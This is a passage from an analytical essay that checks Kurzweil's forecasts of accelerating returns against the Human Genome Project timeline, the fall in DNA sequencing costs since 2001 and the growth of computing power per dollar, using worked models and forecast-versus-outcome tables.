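Spending and unit cost were connected. Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* quotes Collins citing economies of scale in the pilot projects. If larger centres sequence more cheaply, extra money lowers the unit cost as well as buying more sequence, and the split above understates the effect of spending. The experience curve has a similar effect. A forecaster who knew only the dates and the output could not have separated these causes, and would have had no warning if Congress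 or the Wellcome Trust had decided to spend less.

### Competition from Celera

In 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced its own plan to sequence the human genome. Both Celera and the public project used shotgun sequencing, in which a laboratory breaks DNA into random fragments, reads them and uses a computer to find where they overlap. The public project first divided the genome into mapped pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 bases and applied the method to each piece, while Celera applied it to the whole genome at once.

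Celera's approach saved the cost of making the map, which was about 1 percent of the total cost of sequencing. But more than half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, and a computer can easily join fragments from different copies of a repeat by mistake. The public project's scientists expected to spend more on correcting such mistakes at the end if they used Celera's method. Celera planned to combine its data with the sequence the public project released daily, so its progress does not show how quickly a company could have done the work alone.

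The competition probably influenced the timetable. Five months after setting a target of December 2001 for a rough sequence, the public project moved the date forward to spring 2000. Russo describes the private efforts as "nipping at its heels", while the National Human Genome Research Institute attributed the new date to the success of the pilot projects. These explanations can both be true, because the pilots showed that the centres could work faster and competition from Celera gave them a reason to do so immediately.

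Celera also strengthened the case for producing a rough sequence first, which the project had rejected in 1995. Some scientists worried that companies would build private databases and restrict access to them, while others wanted the data sooner. It is unclear from the record when the public project would have finished without a rival, but Celera probably affected the timing of the rough sequence more than that of the finished one. In October 1998, after Celera's announcement, the agencies published a plan that set 2003 as the date for the finished sequence, and later changes did not move that date.

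### Draft, finished and gap-free genomes

The project's fastest growth was in the working draft, a rough version of the sequence. Draft coverage rose from about 10 percent of the genome to more than 90 percent in the roughly fifteen months up to June 2000, an average doubling time of less than five months. The finished sequence only doubled between June 1999 and June 2000. The project's growth curve is therefore much steeper if the draft is counted as the endpoint instead of the finished sequence.

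A draft is cheaper because random reading covers most of the genome quickly and then brings diminishing returns. Suppose the fragments fall evenly at random and a laboratory reads each base c times on average. The share of bases that it misses completely is then

missed share = e^(−c)

| Average number of readings (c) | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.01% |

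The draft reached an average of about 4.5 readings of each base. In this model, doubling that work adds only about one percentage point to the share of the genome covered, although the extra readings also help to correct errors. If the machines' output grows exponentially, the share covered will follow an S-curve with a ceiling at 100 percent. A real genome is harder to complete than the model suggests, because some stretches are difficult to copy in the laboratory and repeated sequences make the pieces hard to assemble correctly.

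To turn the draft into finished sequence, the centres raised coverage to between eight and ten readings, and then specialists closed the gaps and resolved doubtful places one at a time. In 1998 this specialist work took more labour than the random reading, and automation had helped it less. This probably explains why the rate of finishing stayed about the same after 2000 while the machines kept improving.

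Researchers could search the draft sequence for genes years before the finished version, and even in its unfinished parts about 91 percent of the bases had an estimated error rate below one in 10,000. But the sequence was fragmented. Half of its bases lay in unbroken stretches shorter than about 82,000 bases, while a typical human chromosome has more than 100 million.

The declaration of April 2003 also used a limited definition of "complete". In 1990 the planners set out to determine the complete sequence of human DNA, but by the end the Department of Energy measured success against a goal of sequencing 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome. The project achieved 99 percent. The definition left out most of the highly repetitive DNA, including the regions around the centromeres, where the two halves of a duplicated chromosome join. About 8 percent of the genome was missing.

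The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gap-free human genome sequence in 2022. It added nearly 200 million bases and covered every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. The consortium used machines that could read tens of thousands of bases or more in one piece, long enough to span many of the repeated sequences. The Human Genome Project's machines read only several hundred bases at a time. More of these short readings, however many, would not have resolved the longest repeats, because fragments from different copies can look the same.

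The first 92 percent of the genome therefore took 13 years and the last 8 percent took another 19. The straight-line forecast from 1998, which gave early 2030, is wrong by eight years instead of 27 when measured against a gap-free sequence. The smaller error is a coincidence, because the forecast assumed the centres would keep reading DNA slowly, whereas the delay came from regions their method could not read. Kurzweil can fairly count the long-reading machines as a new method taking over from one that had reached its limit, but nobody could have predicted when they would arrive from the fall in sequencing costs before 2003.

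## The cost of DNA sequencing since 2001

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the best record of sequencing costs after the Human Genome Project, covering the centres it funds. In September 2001, sequencing a human-sized genome cost these centres about $95.3 million. *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* (Komadina) gives the institute's figure for 2022 as $525.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 181,000-fold in less than 21 years. It halved about 17.5 times, once every 1.2 years on average. If it had followed Moore's law and halved every two years, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in May 2022, when the record ends.

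### What the figures count

The cost per genome is a calculation, and for most of the period the centres were not sequencing many whole human genomes. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that the institute starts with the cost of a million bases of raw sequence and scales it up:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

The institute assumed coverage (the average number of times each base is read) of 6 through 2007, 10 for the January 2008 report, and 30 after that. For September 2001, the formula gives $5,292 per megabase × 3,000 megabases × 6, or $95.3 million.

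Real projects could cost more than the institute's estimates. The dog genome, published in 2005 and similar in size to ours, cost about $30 million, while the estimate for October of that year was $13.8 million. Part of the gap arises because projects last for years and their early stages are done at higher prices.

The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the price of the machines spread over three years. They leave out the cost of checking quality, developing new methods, managing individual projects and doing all later analysis, including finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the series ignores inflation, but adjusting for it would make little difference to a fall of this size.

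The product being priced also changed, because the estimates since 2008 have assumed that a laboratory can align its short reads to an existing human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the "$1,000 genome" is really a $1,000 alignment, and point out that the expensive first genome made the cheap later ones possible. NHGRI says most human genomes produced today are drafts, not finished sequences as the Human Genome Project defined them.

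### An uneven fall

The average halving time of 1.2 years does not describe any part of the record well.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 4 years |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 3 months |
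| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 5.3 years |

Two-thirds of the halvings came in the two fast periods, which together lasted four and a half years. Until 2007 the cost fell somewhat faster than Moore's law, and at almost the same rate as in Kurzweil's chart for 1990 to 2004, but the pace varied. The cost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, around the time the institute began moving to a narrower definition of production costs, which may explain some of the drop.

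Between April 2012 and October 2014, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by only 3 percent. After the second fast period, the cost again fell more slowly than Moore's law.

### The break in 2008

The institute's figures up to October 2007 come from machines that used Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s. An enzyme copies a DNA fragment many times, using normal bases mixed with a few altered ones that stop the copying wherever they are added. This produces copies of every length, each with a coloured dye that identifies its last base. The machine sorts the copies by length in a capillary and reads the colours in order. Each capillary handled one fragment at a time, and a large machine had 96 capillaries.

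Massively parallel sequencing reads millions of DNA fragments at once as an enzyme copies them. In Illumina's version, which soon dominated the market, the fragments stick to a glass surface called a flow cell, and each one is copied in place into a small cluster. The machine then washes dyed bases over the glass. Each base carries a chemical block, so every growing strand takes up one base and stops. A camera photographs the surface, the machine removes the dye and the block, and the next cycle begins. After a hundred cycles, the machine has read a hundred bases from every cluster.

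With Sanger sequencing, reading twice as many fragments took twice as many reactions and capillary runs, so engineers could lower the cost per fragment only by making each reaction or run cheaper. On a flow cell, all the fragments share the same chemicals and images, so fitting twice as many clusters on the glass nearly halves the cost of reading each one.

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million raw bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. But the new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, down from 500 to 600, and short reads are harder to piece together. The institute therefore raised its assumed coverage from 6-fold to 30-fold, so the cost per genome fell by a factor of only 5.3.

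Nobody could have predicted this jump by extending a trend line through the earlier costs, because those costs reflected only the centres' use of capillary machines. Specialists had good reason to expect a break in the trend, though probably not to predict its size, because a company was selling a parallel sequencer by 2005 and the institute was funding research aimed at a $1,000 genome. The break also looks more sudden in the record than it was in the laboratories, because the institute left the new machines out of its cost series until January 2008.

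This is a good example of Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when an old one nears its limit. The drop in 2015 came instead from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system, which used much the same chemistry as earlier machines but ran many instruments in parallel. A lack of competition may explain some of the plateau before that drop. Illumina became so dominant that the institute stopped collecting figures on two rival platforms at the start of 2013, and a company with few rivals has little reason to pass on its savings.

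The institute's sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, while the centres' yearly output rose more than 100,000-fold. Higher public spending therefore did not drive the fall in cost, although it partly had during the Human Genome Project. These budgets do not include the manufacturers' investment in better machines.

Cost fell more steadily relative to cumulative output, as plotted on an experience curve, than relative to time. From 2001 to 2007, cost fell by about 40 percent with each doubling of the centres' cumulative output. The rate was again about 40 percent from 2011 to 2022, although cost took much longer to halve. Between 2007 and 2011 it was 58 percent, so the effect of the change in method is still visible. The match between the first and last periods is partly luck, since the count excludes sequencing done before 2001 or at other centres.

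### Extending the trends

A forecaster in October 2007 had six years of fairly regular data. A straight line through the cost would have reached zero by the end of 2009, so a sensible linear forecast has to use the amount of sequence that a fixed sum buys. In October 2006, $1 million bought 9.5 percent of a genome, and a year later it bought 14 percent. In the linear forecasts below, this amount grows every year by the latest year's gain. In the exponential forecasts, the cost keeps halving at the average rate for the period shown.

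| Forecast | October 2011 | April 2015 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, made in October 2007 | $3.1 million | $2.1 million | $1.3 million |
| Exponential, from 2001 to 2007 | $1.3 million | $290,000 | $14,000 |
| Linear, made in October 2011 | | $2,200 | $880 |
| Exponential, from 2008 to 2011 | | $29 | $0.0004 |
| Institute's figure | $7,743 | $4,211 | $525 |

The exponential forecast from 2007 was much more accurate than the linear one in the long run, but its predicted cost was still 168 times too high for 2011 and 27 times too high for 2022. Kurzweil's warning that forecasters expect too little progress therefore applies here even to people who extrapolated exponentially.

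For forecasts made from 2011, the result is reversed. The exponential forecast was 145 times too low within three and a half years, and its price for 2022 is absurdly low. The linear forecast was wrong by less than a factor of two for both 2015 and 2022. It benefited from an unusually good final year, but a line based on the average gain since January 2008 would also have done well, predicting about $4,000 for 2015 and $2,000 for 2022.

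An exponential forecast based on a longer record would still have been wrong. Extrapolating the average halving time from 2001 to 2011 gives a cost of 39 cents per genome in 2022. A forecaster in 2011 could also have pointed out that the decline was accelerating, as Kurzweil's double exponential growth requires. The evidence for double exponential growth was strongest just before the plateau began.

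### Prices in late 2026

Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace the institute's series, because laboratories now choose between machines that produce different kinds of data. We depend mostly on the manufacturers for recent prices, and their headline figures often leave out much of what the institute counted.

Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) puts the price of sequencing a genome at around $600 before a new company, Ultima Genomics, announced a $100 genome in 2022. Ultima replaced the glass flow cell with a cheaper silicon wafer that holds more DNA, and used machine learning to read the sequence from images. Illumina soon responded with a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $200.

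In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome at 30-fold coverage, using new consumables that double the number of reads per wafer. That price excludes the machine, staff, sample preparation and overheads. In February, the company priced its larger model at $1.25 million and said that it could sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years, as in the institute's accounts, the purchase price adds about $7 per genome at full capacity, or about $70 for a laboratory that sequences 6,000 a year.

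Other prices are considerably higher. *Sequencing Costs*, an independent list for researchers, gives about $3 per billion bases as of August 2025, or $270 for 30-fold coverage, excluding sample preparation. Illumina (2026) lists a product that covers difficult regions better at $395, including consumables and analysis. Human Longevity (2026) sells a genome with automated interpretation to the public for $599.

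Ultima's advertised price fell from $100 to $60 in a little over four years, a halving time of about six years, which is close to the slow pace at the end of the institute's series. Placing Ultima's $60 after the institute's $525 therefore does not show that the fast decline has returned. The arrival of a competitor in 2022 may have brought a third sudden drop in what laboratories pay, but we cannot measure it without a consistent series.

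### What cheap sequencing delivered

Kurzweil has said that reading the genome was only the start of understanding it. In 2010, ten years after the draft sequence, Francis Collins, who had led the project, wrote in Nature that its consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest and that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He listed some gains, including new cancer drugs and tests that help doctors decide whether a patient with breast cancer needs chemotherapy. Craig Venter, who had led Celera, told Der Spiegel the same year that the medical benefits were close to zero.

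By January 2010, DNA sequencing was about 2,000 times cheaper than in 2001, but drug companies were producing fewer new drugs per research dollar than in earlier decades. A forecaster could not have foreseen this gap from the sequencing cost data, because the data measure the price of an input to medical research.

Cheap sequencing has helped medicine most quickly where the DNA sequence provides most of the information needed. Laboratories can screen for Down's syndrome by counting DNA fragments in a pregnant woman's blood and checking for a surplus from chromosome 21. In January 2020, researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Doctors also use sequencing to find the cause of rare inherited illnesses, sometimes in newborn babies in intensive care.

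Common diseases are much harder to explain from a person's genome. A typical genome differs from the reference sequence at several million places, and most of these differences have little or no known effect. Many variants may each change the risk of heart disease slightly, alongside diet, smoking and age. Sequencing identifies the variants but not their effects, so researchers have to compare the health of very large groups of people or test the variants in the laboratory to find out which ones matter.

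The Genetic Literacy Project reported in 2023 that doctors still used sequencing mainly for certain cancer patients and people with undiagnosed illnesses. Studies had found that nearly 12 percent of healthy people who have their genome sequenced carry a variant linked to a disease that doctors can monitor, treat or prevent. But interpretation and counselling often cost several thousand dollars, which insurers did not always pay. If those services cost $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $600 to $60 would lower the total bill by only 15 percent.

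Automated interpretation may reduce that cost, and Human Longevity's $599 product suggests that it already has for some customers. The company says it checks more than 10,000 variants and reanalyses each genome as new research appears. Software can apply existing knowledge cheaply, but customers will still learn nothing useful about variants that nobody understands.

Cheaper sequencing does help researchers gather that knowledge, which is the kind of feedback Kurzweil's law describes. A project led by the Mayo Clinic with Thermo Fisher Scientific plans to use Ultima's machines to sequence one million samples and combine the results with protein measurements and patients' medical histories. A study of that size would have been unaffordable in 2010. But however cheap sequencing becomes, researchers will still have to wait for the participants to grow older to learn which variants lead to many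 common diseases.

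## Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence for the law of accelerating returns is the falling price of computation. He developed this example more fully than his others, with a mathematical model and dated forecasts that we can now check.

### Forty-nine machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by magnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip.

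The points on Kurzweil's logarithmic chart curved upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would have produced a straight line. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil added that smaller transistors also switch faster. Twice as many transistors running twice as fast give four times the computing power in two years, which is a doubling every year.

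### Joining the S-curves

Kurzweil describes the progress of each kind of hardware as an S-curve. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios and were ready to replace tubes. He argues that this is the usual pattern, because research money moves to possible successors as a method matures.

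Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how high each one rises and when the next arrives. Suppose every new method raises the ceiling on computing power per dollar a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. If a new method takes over every 20 years, computing power per dollar doubles every two years on average. If one takes 40 years to arrive, the average doubling time over that period is four years. Kurzweil's evidence that new methods arrive on time is four past changes of hardware, which he chose knowing they had worked.

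Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. In *celebrating*, a reissue of older essays, Kurzweil (2020) describes the next method as "massively parallel computing in three dimensions", modelled on the brain. He was right about parallel computing, as AI processors now carry out thousands of calculations at once, mostly for neural networks. Manufacturers also stack these processors' memory chips in layers, but the processors still consist of silicon transistors in a mostly flat layer, and nanotubes have not replaced them.

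### From feedback to a double exponential

Kurzweil's model starts from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn accumulates in proportion to V, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. With k for the product ab and W₀ for the knowledge at the start, the solution is ordinary exponential growth:

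W = W₀ e^(kt)

This has a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking one. He therefore added the total spending on computers, N, which he also took to grow exponentially. If more computers in use produce more knowledge, then

dW/dt = kNW, with N = e^(gt)

Dividing by W and integrating over time gives

W = W₀ exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

The growth rate of knowledge is now k e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially. This is what Kurzweil means by double exponential growth.

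The solution printed in his essay, (b^(ct))^(dt), is a different curve that grows more slowly. The exponents multiply to give b^(cdt²), so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. If both curves are growing at 10 percent a year after 50 years and at 20 percent after 100, then after 200 years the printed curve will be growing at 40 percent a year and the double exponential at 80 percent.

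This slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because the formula he fitted to his data is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000.

### How much rests on the feedback

The model assumes that doubling what engineers know also doubles the rate at which they learn more. A more general version lets the strength of this feedback vary:

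dW/dt = kW^p

Kurzweil's basic model has p = 1. For any other value, starting from W = 1, the solution is

W = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

If p is below 1, growth is polynomial and slows in percentage terms. If p is above 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date. In the next table, k is 0.1, so every case starts out growing at 10 percent a year.

| Strength of feedback (p) | Knowledge after 100 years |
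|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | Infinite in year 100 |
| 1.5 | Infinite in year 20 |

Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the model's predicted gain from thousandfold to impossible, so we would need to know p very precisely to use the model for forecasting. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because independent improvements multiply each other's effect, as when a better circuit is used in a better processor design. But engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, and the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

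Kurzweil's model makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending, which does not fit his own data well. In the fitted formula, that growth rate rose only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, while spending on computers went from almost nothing to more than a trillion dollars a year. Extra money must therefore have sped up progress far less than the model assumes.

### An independent record

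Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a larger record of 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the personal computers of 2006. He measured how fast each could do standard tasks, such as additions for the early machines and suites of test programs for the later ones. The next table gives his rates of cost decline as halving times, beside the doubling times from Kurzweil's formula at about the middle of each period.

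| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus's record |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 3.2 years (in 1920) | More than 100 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

Both records show very fast progress after the Second World War, with the fastest near the end of the century, but they differ greatly for the decades before the war. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a gain of about 10,000-fold, while Nordhaus's trend gives about 12-fold. He places the break in the trend at 1944 and finds that the decline in cost before then was too small to distinguish from zero.

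Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each counted. Nordhaus included estimates of operating costs, which were high when a clerk had to work the machine, while Kurzweil's figures depend on the machine's price. Nordhaus also warns that his early estimates contain large errors, and he trusted the price and performance data for only 12 of 32 early technologies. But he describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo that shows how little the machines had achieved, in which a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

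In Nordhaus's record, growth in computing power per dollar slowed for three decades after 1945, picked up sharply and then slowed a little. He could not explain the slow period. If the wartime acceleration was a single event caused by electronics and military funding, there is less reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) statistically tested the shape of such curves using six measures of data storage, transmission and calculation, most of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they rejected a plain exponential in favour of growth with a shrinking doubling time, which supports Kurzweil's account of past growth.

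It gives much less support to his extrapolation. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential, a pair of exponentials joined at a break, and a curve equivalent to the feedback equation above with p greater than 1. The pair of exponentials scored best on five of the six measures, but by margins too small to be conclusive. The curves lie close together over the period with data but "diverge wildly" when extended by a few decades.

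### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection. By his formula, $1,000 buys 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second in 2000, 1.1 × 10^16 in 2023, and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026. The amount passes his estimate for the brain late in 2023.

AI companies spent more on NVIDIA's H100 than on any other processor in 2023 and 2024, which makes it a good one to compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 buys 3.8 × 10^13 operations per second. Matching Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain would take 20 H100s, which would cost $520,000.

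Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process, so Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying their operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing the result by 16 gives the 16-bit equivalents in this table.

| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's 2026 figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2025 price) | 16-bit | 3.8 × 10^13 | 2,900 times |
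| Average AI chip purchase, late 2025 | 16-bit equivalent | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,300 times |
| Google TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 16-bit equivalent | 2.3 × 10^14 | 490 times |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 4-bit | 3.6 × 10^14 | 310 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card | 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 130 times |

The gaming card, which NVIDIA launched in January 2025 at $1,999, is closest to the personal computer Kurzweil had in mind, although its price excludes the rest of the machine. Low precision is a fair basis for the comparison, because he wrote that his figures from 2000 on assumed the simple calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. His $1,000 would be about $1,900 today, and adjusting for this inflation nearly halves each gap, but the forecast is still off by a factor of 70 or more.

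A forecaster in 2000 who started from Kurzweil's figure for that year could have reached very different answers for 2026.

| Forecast made in 2000 | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the latest year's gain | 3.1 × 10^10 |
| Doubling every two years | 2.1 × 10^13 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 4.1 × 10^14 |
| Doubling every 1.2 years, the formula's pace in 2000 | 7.8 × 10^15 |
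| Kurzweil's double exponential | 1.1 × 10^17 |

Compared with the average AI chip at 16 bits, the linear forecast is too low by a factor of about 2,800, and Kurzweil's double exponential is too high by a factor of about 1,300. Kurzweil was right that a linear forecast would fail badly, but his own was not much better. A plain exponential with Moore's two-year doubling time comes within a factor of five.

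Growth rates test the claimed acceleration more directly, since they do not depend on the starting point. In Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar grows by 78 percent a year in 2000 and by 120 percent in 2026. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives a slower rate for leading data centre hardware, using prices that include the server around each chip. At Epoch AI's and Rahman's rates, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second some time between about 2036 (counting 4-bit operations on a GB300) and 2046 (counting 16-bit equivalents and using the slower growth rate).

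Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much better. He expected the largest to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013, working with 64-bit numbers. Supercomputer builders can make up for slow improvement in processors by buying more of them, but the forecast for $1,000 depends entirely on how much computing each dollar buys. Builders of today's data centres can also buy more processors. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 75,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain when working with 16-bit numbers.

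### What slowed and what kept going

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, was the first source of growth to stall. In Nordhaus's record, the typical machine's clock speed rose tenfold between the 1990s and the years 2000 to 2006, when it reached 1.8 billion cycles per second. Another two decades at that pace would have taken it well past 100 billion, but the fastest desktop processors now run at about 6 billion.

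The cause was heat. A chip's power consumption is roughly

power = transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

When engineers shortened transistors by 30 percent, twice as many fitted in the same area. Capacitance (the charge a transistor needs per volt) and voltage each fell by 30 percent, and the clock could run about 40 percent faster. Each transistor then used half as much power, so the chip as a whole used no more than before. Around 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off. Without lower voltages, each new generation of chips would have used twice as much power as the last, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds. This removed the faster switching that Kurzweil had relied on to turn Moore's two-year doubling into a yearly one.

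For decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper, because a factory could fit more of them on a silicon wafer for only a little more money. But factories became very expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate by Jurvetson that the cost of a new one doubled every three years. By most industry accounts, the cost per transistor has fallen only slowly since the early 2010s. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) take new types of chip and cloud computing into account and conclude that the overall cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline slowed from the mid-2010s.

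Manufacturers kept performance growing by using transistors differently. A graphics processor (GPU) has many simple cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). In 2017 NVIDIA added circuits designed only for this work. Each could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third in a single clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. AI developers also moved to less precise numbers, and in 2024 NVIDIA introduced hardware for 4-bit numbers.

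These methods help some calculations much more than others. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues measured how long different properties of these chips took to double between the mid-2000s and 2025.

| Property | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 years |
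| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
| Release price | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

Performance per chip grew faster than Moore's law at 16 and 32 bits, but chip prices also rose. Performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years at 16 bits and every two and a half years at 32. Progress has been much slower for climate scientists whose simulations need 64-bit numbers than for AI companies using the same chips.

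Bandwidth, or how fast data moves between memory and processor, limits how many of the extra operations programs can use. Over ten years at these rates, 16-bit performance grows 127-fold and bandwidth only eightfold. Engineers can work around this by reusing data already on the chip, but many programs still run far below the advertised speed.

Some of these gains also have a clear limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the size of each number twice, and only two more halvings remain before it reaches a single bit. A chip designer can specialise a circuit for matrix multiplication only once, although later versions can handle larger matrices. Kurzweil could fairly call parallel and specialised chips a new S-curve, but it began while the previous one was slowing and so far has not restored the growth rates of the 1990s.

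### Choosing the machines and the measure

Critics of such curves reply that the choice of machines and measures largely determines the result. Kurzweil chose "famous" computers, and a computer often becomes famous by being unusually fast or cheap for its time. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for the version of the chart in his 2005 book, includes online chronologies of computing history, which are likely to favour landmark machines. The long-run slope may still be right, since every period has landmark machines, but selecting them makes the points look more regular than the market was.

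Where an author divides the timeline matters too. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments after seeing the data can tell "any choice of stories". Kurzweil picked his periods of three-year, two-year and one-year doubling this way. Nordhaus also picked his break at 1944 after seeing the data, although Nordhaus used a statistical test to find the date.

Growth rates can differ depending on the test used, even for the same machines. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on 30 personal computers sold within one year, and found that performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one and 24 percent on the other. His own index for the price of computing power fell by 58 percent a year between 1990 and 2002, about twice as fast as the US government's index for personal computers over a similar period. One reason is that a computer contains much more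 than a processor. In late 2005, the Intel processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell computer, and the price of the other parts was falling more slowly.

Researchers disagree in the same way about AI chips. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, treats the gains from special matrix circuits as an addition to the main 16-bit trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues include them and get a doubling time of 1.43 years. They criticise "Huang's law", a faster trend named after NVIDIA's chief executive, because it compares 16-bit operations on old chips with 4-bit operations on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations throughout, so it is consistent but misses the gains from the lower-precision operations that AI companies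 use. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPUs listed a published estimate as slow as 4.4 years per doubling.

Kurzweil updated his curve in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). It now runs from the Zuse 2, a German computer of 1939 that performed 0.0000065 calculations per second per dollar in 2023 money, to Google's TPU v5e of 2023, which performed 130 billion. Over that period, computing power per dollar grew 20-quadrillion-fold, doubling about every year and a half on average. He also calculates that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book appeared, a doubling every 1.3 years.

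These figures show that rapid growth continued long after clock speeds stalled, but they do not show the acceleration he forecast. They also compare a general-purpose computer with a chip built for low-precision AI calculations. In 2023, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second (130 billion per dollar), about one-eightieth of what his 2001 formula gives for that year.

The 2024 book also uses a much lower figure for the brain, 10^14 calculations per second, and by that standard $1,000 did buy the equivalent of a brain in 2023. The lower figure may well be better, since nobody knows how many calculations a computer would need to match a brain. But the predicted date was right because Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain 200-fold. In 2001 he wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude in this estimate would move his dates by only a few years. At the growth rate Epoch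 AI has measured since 2023, a 200-fold increase takes about 13 years.

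## Solar panels and tests of trend extrapolation

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has published projections of solar power for decades, so we can compare what it expected with what companies built. Statisticians have also used the prices of solar panels and dozens of other products to measure how quickly errors in trend forecasts grow.

### Prices and installations

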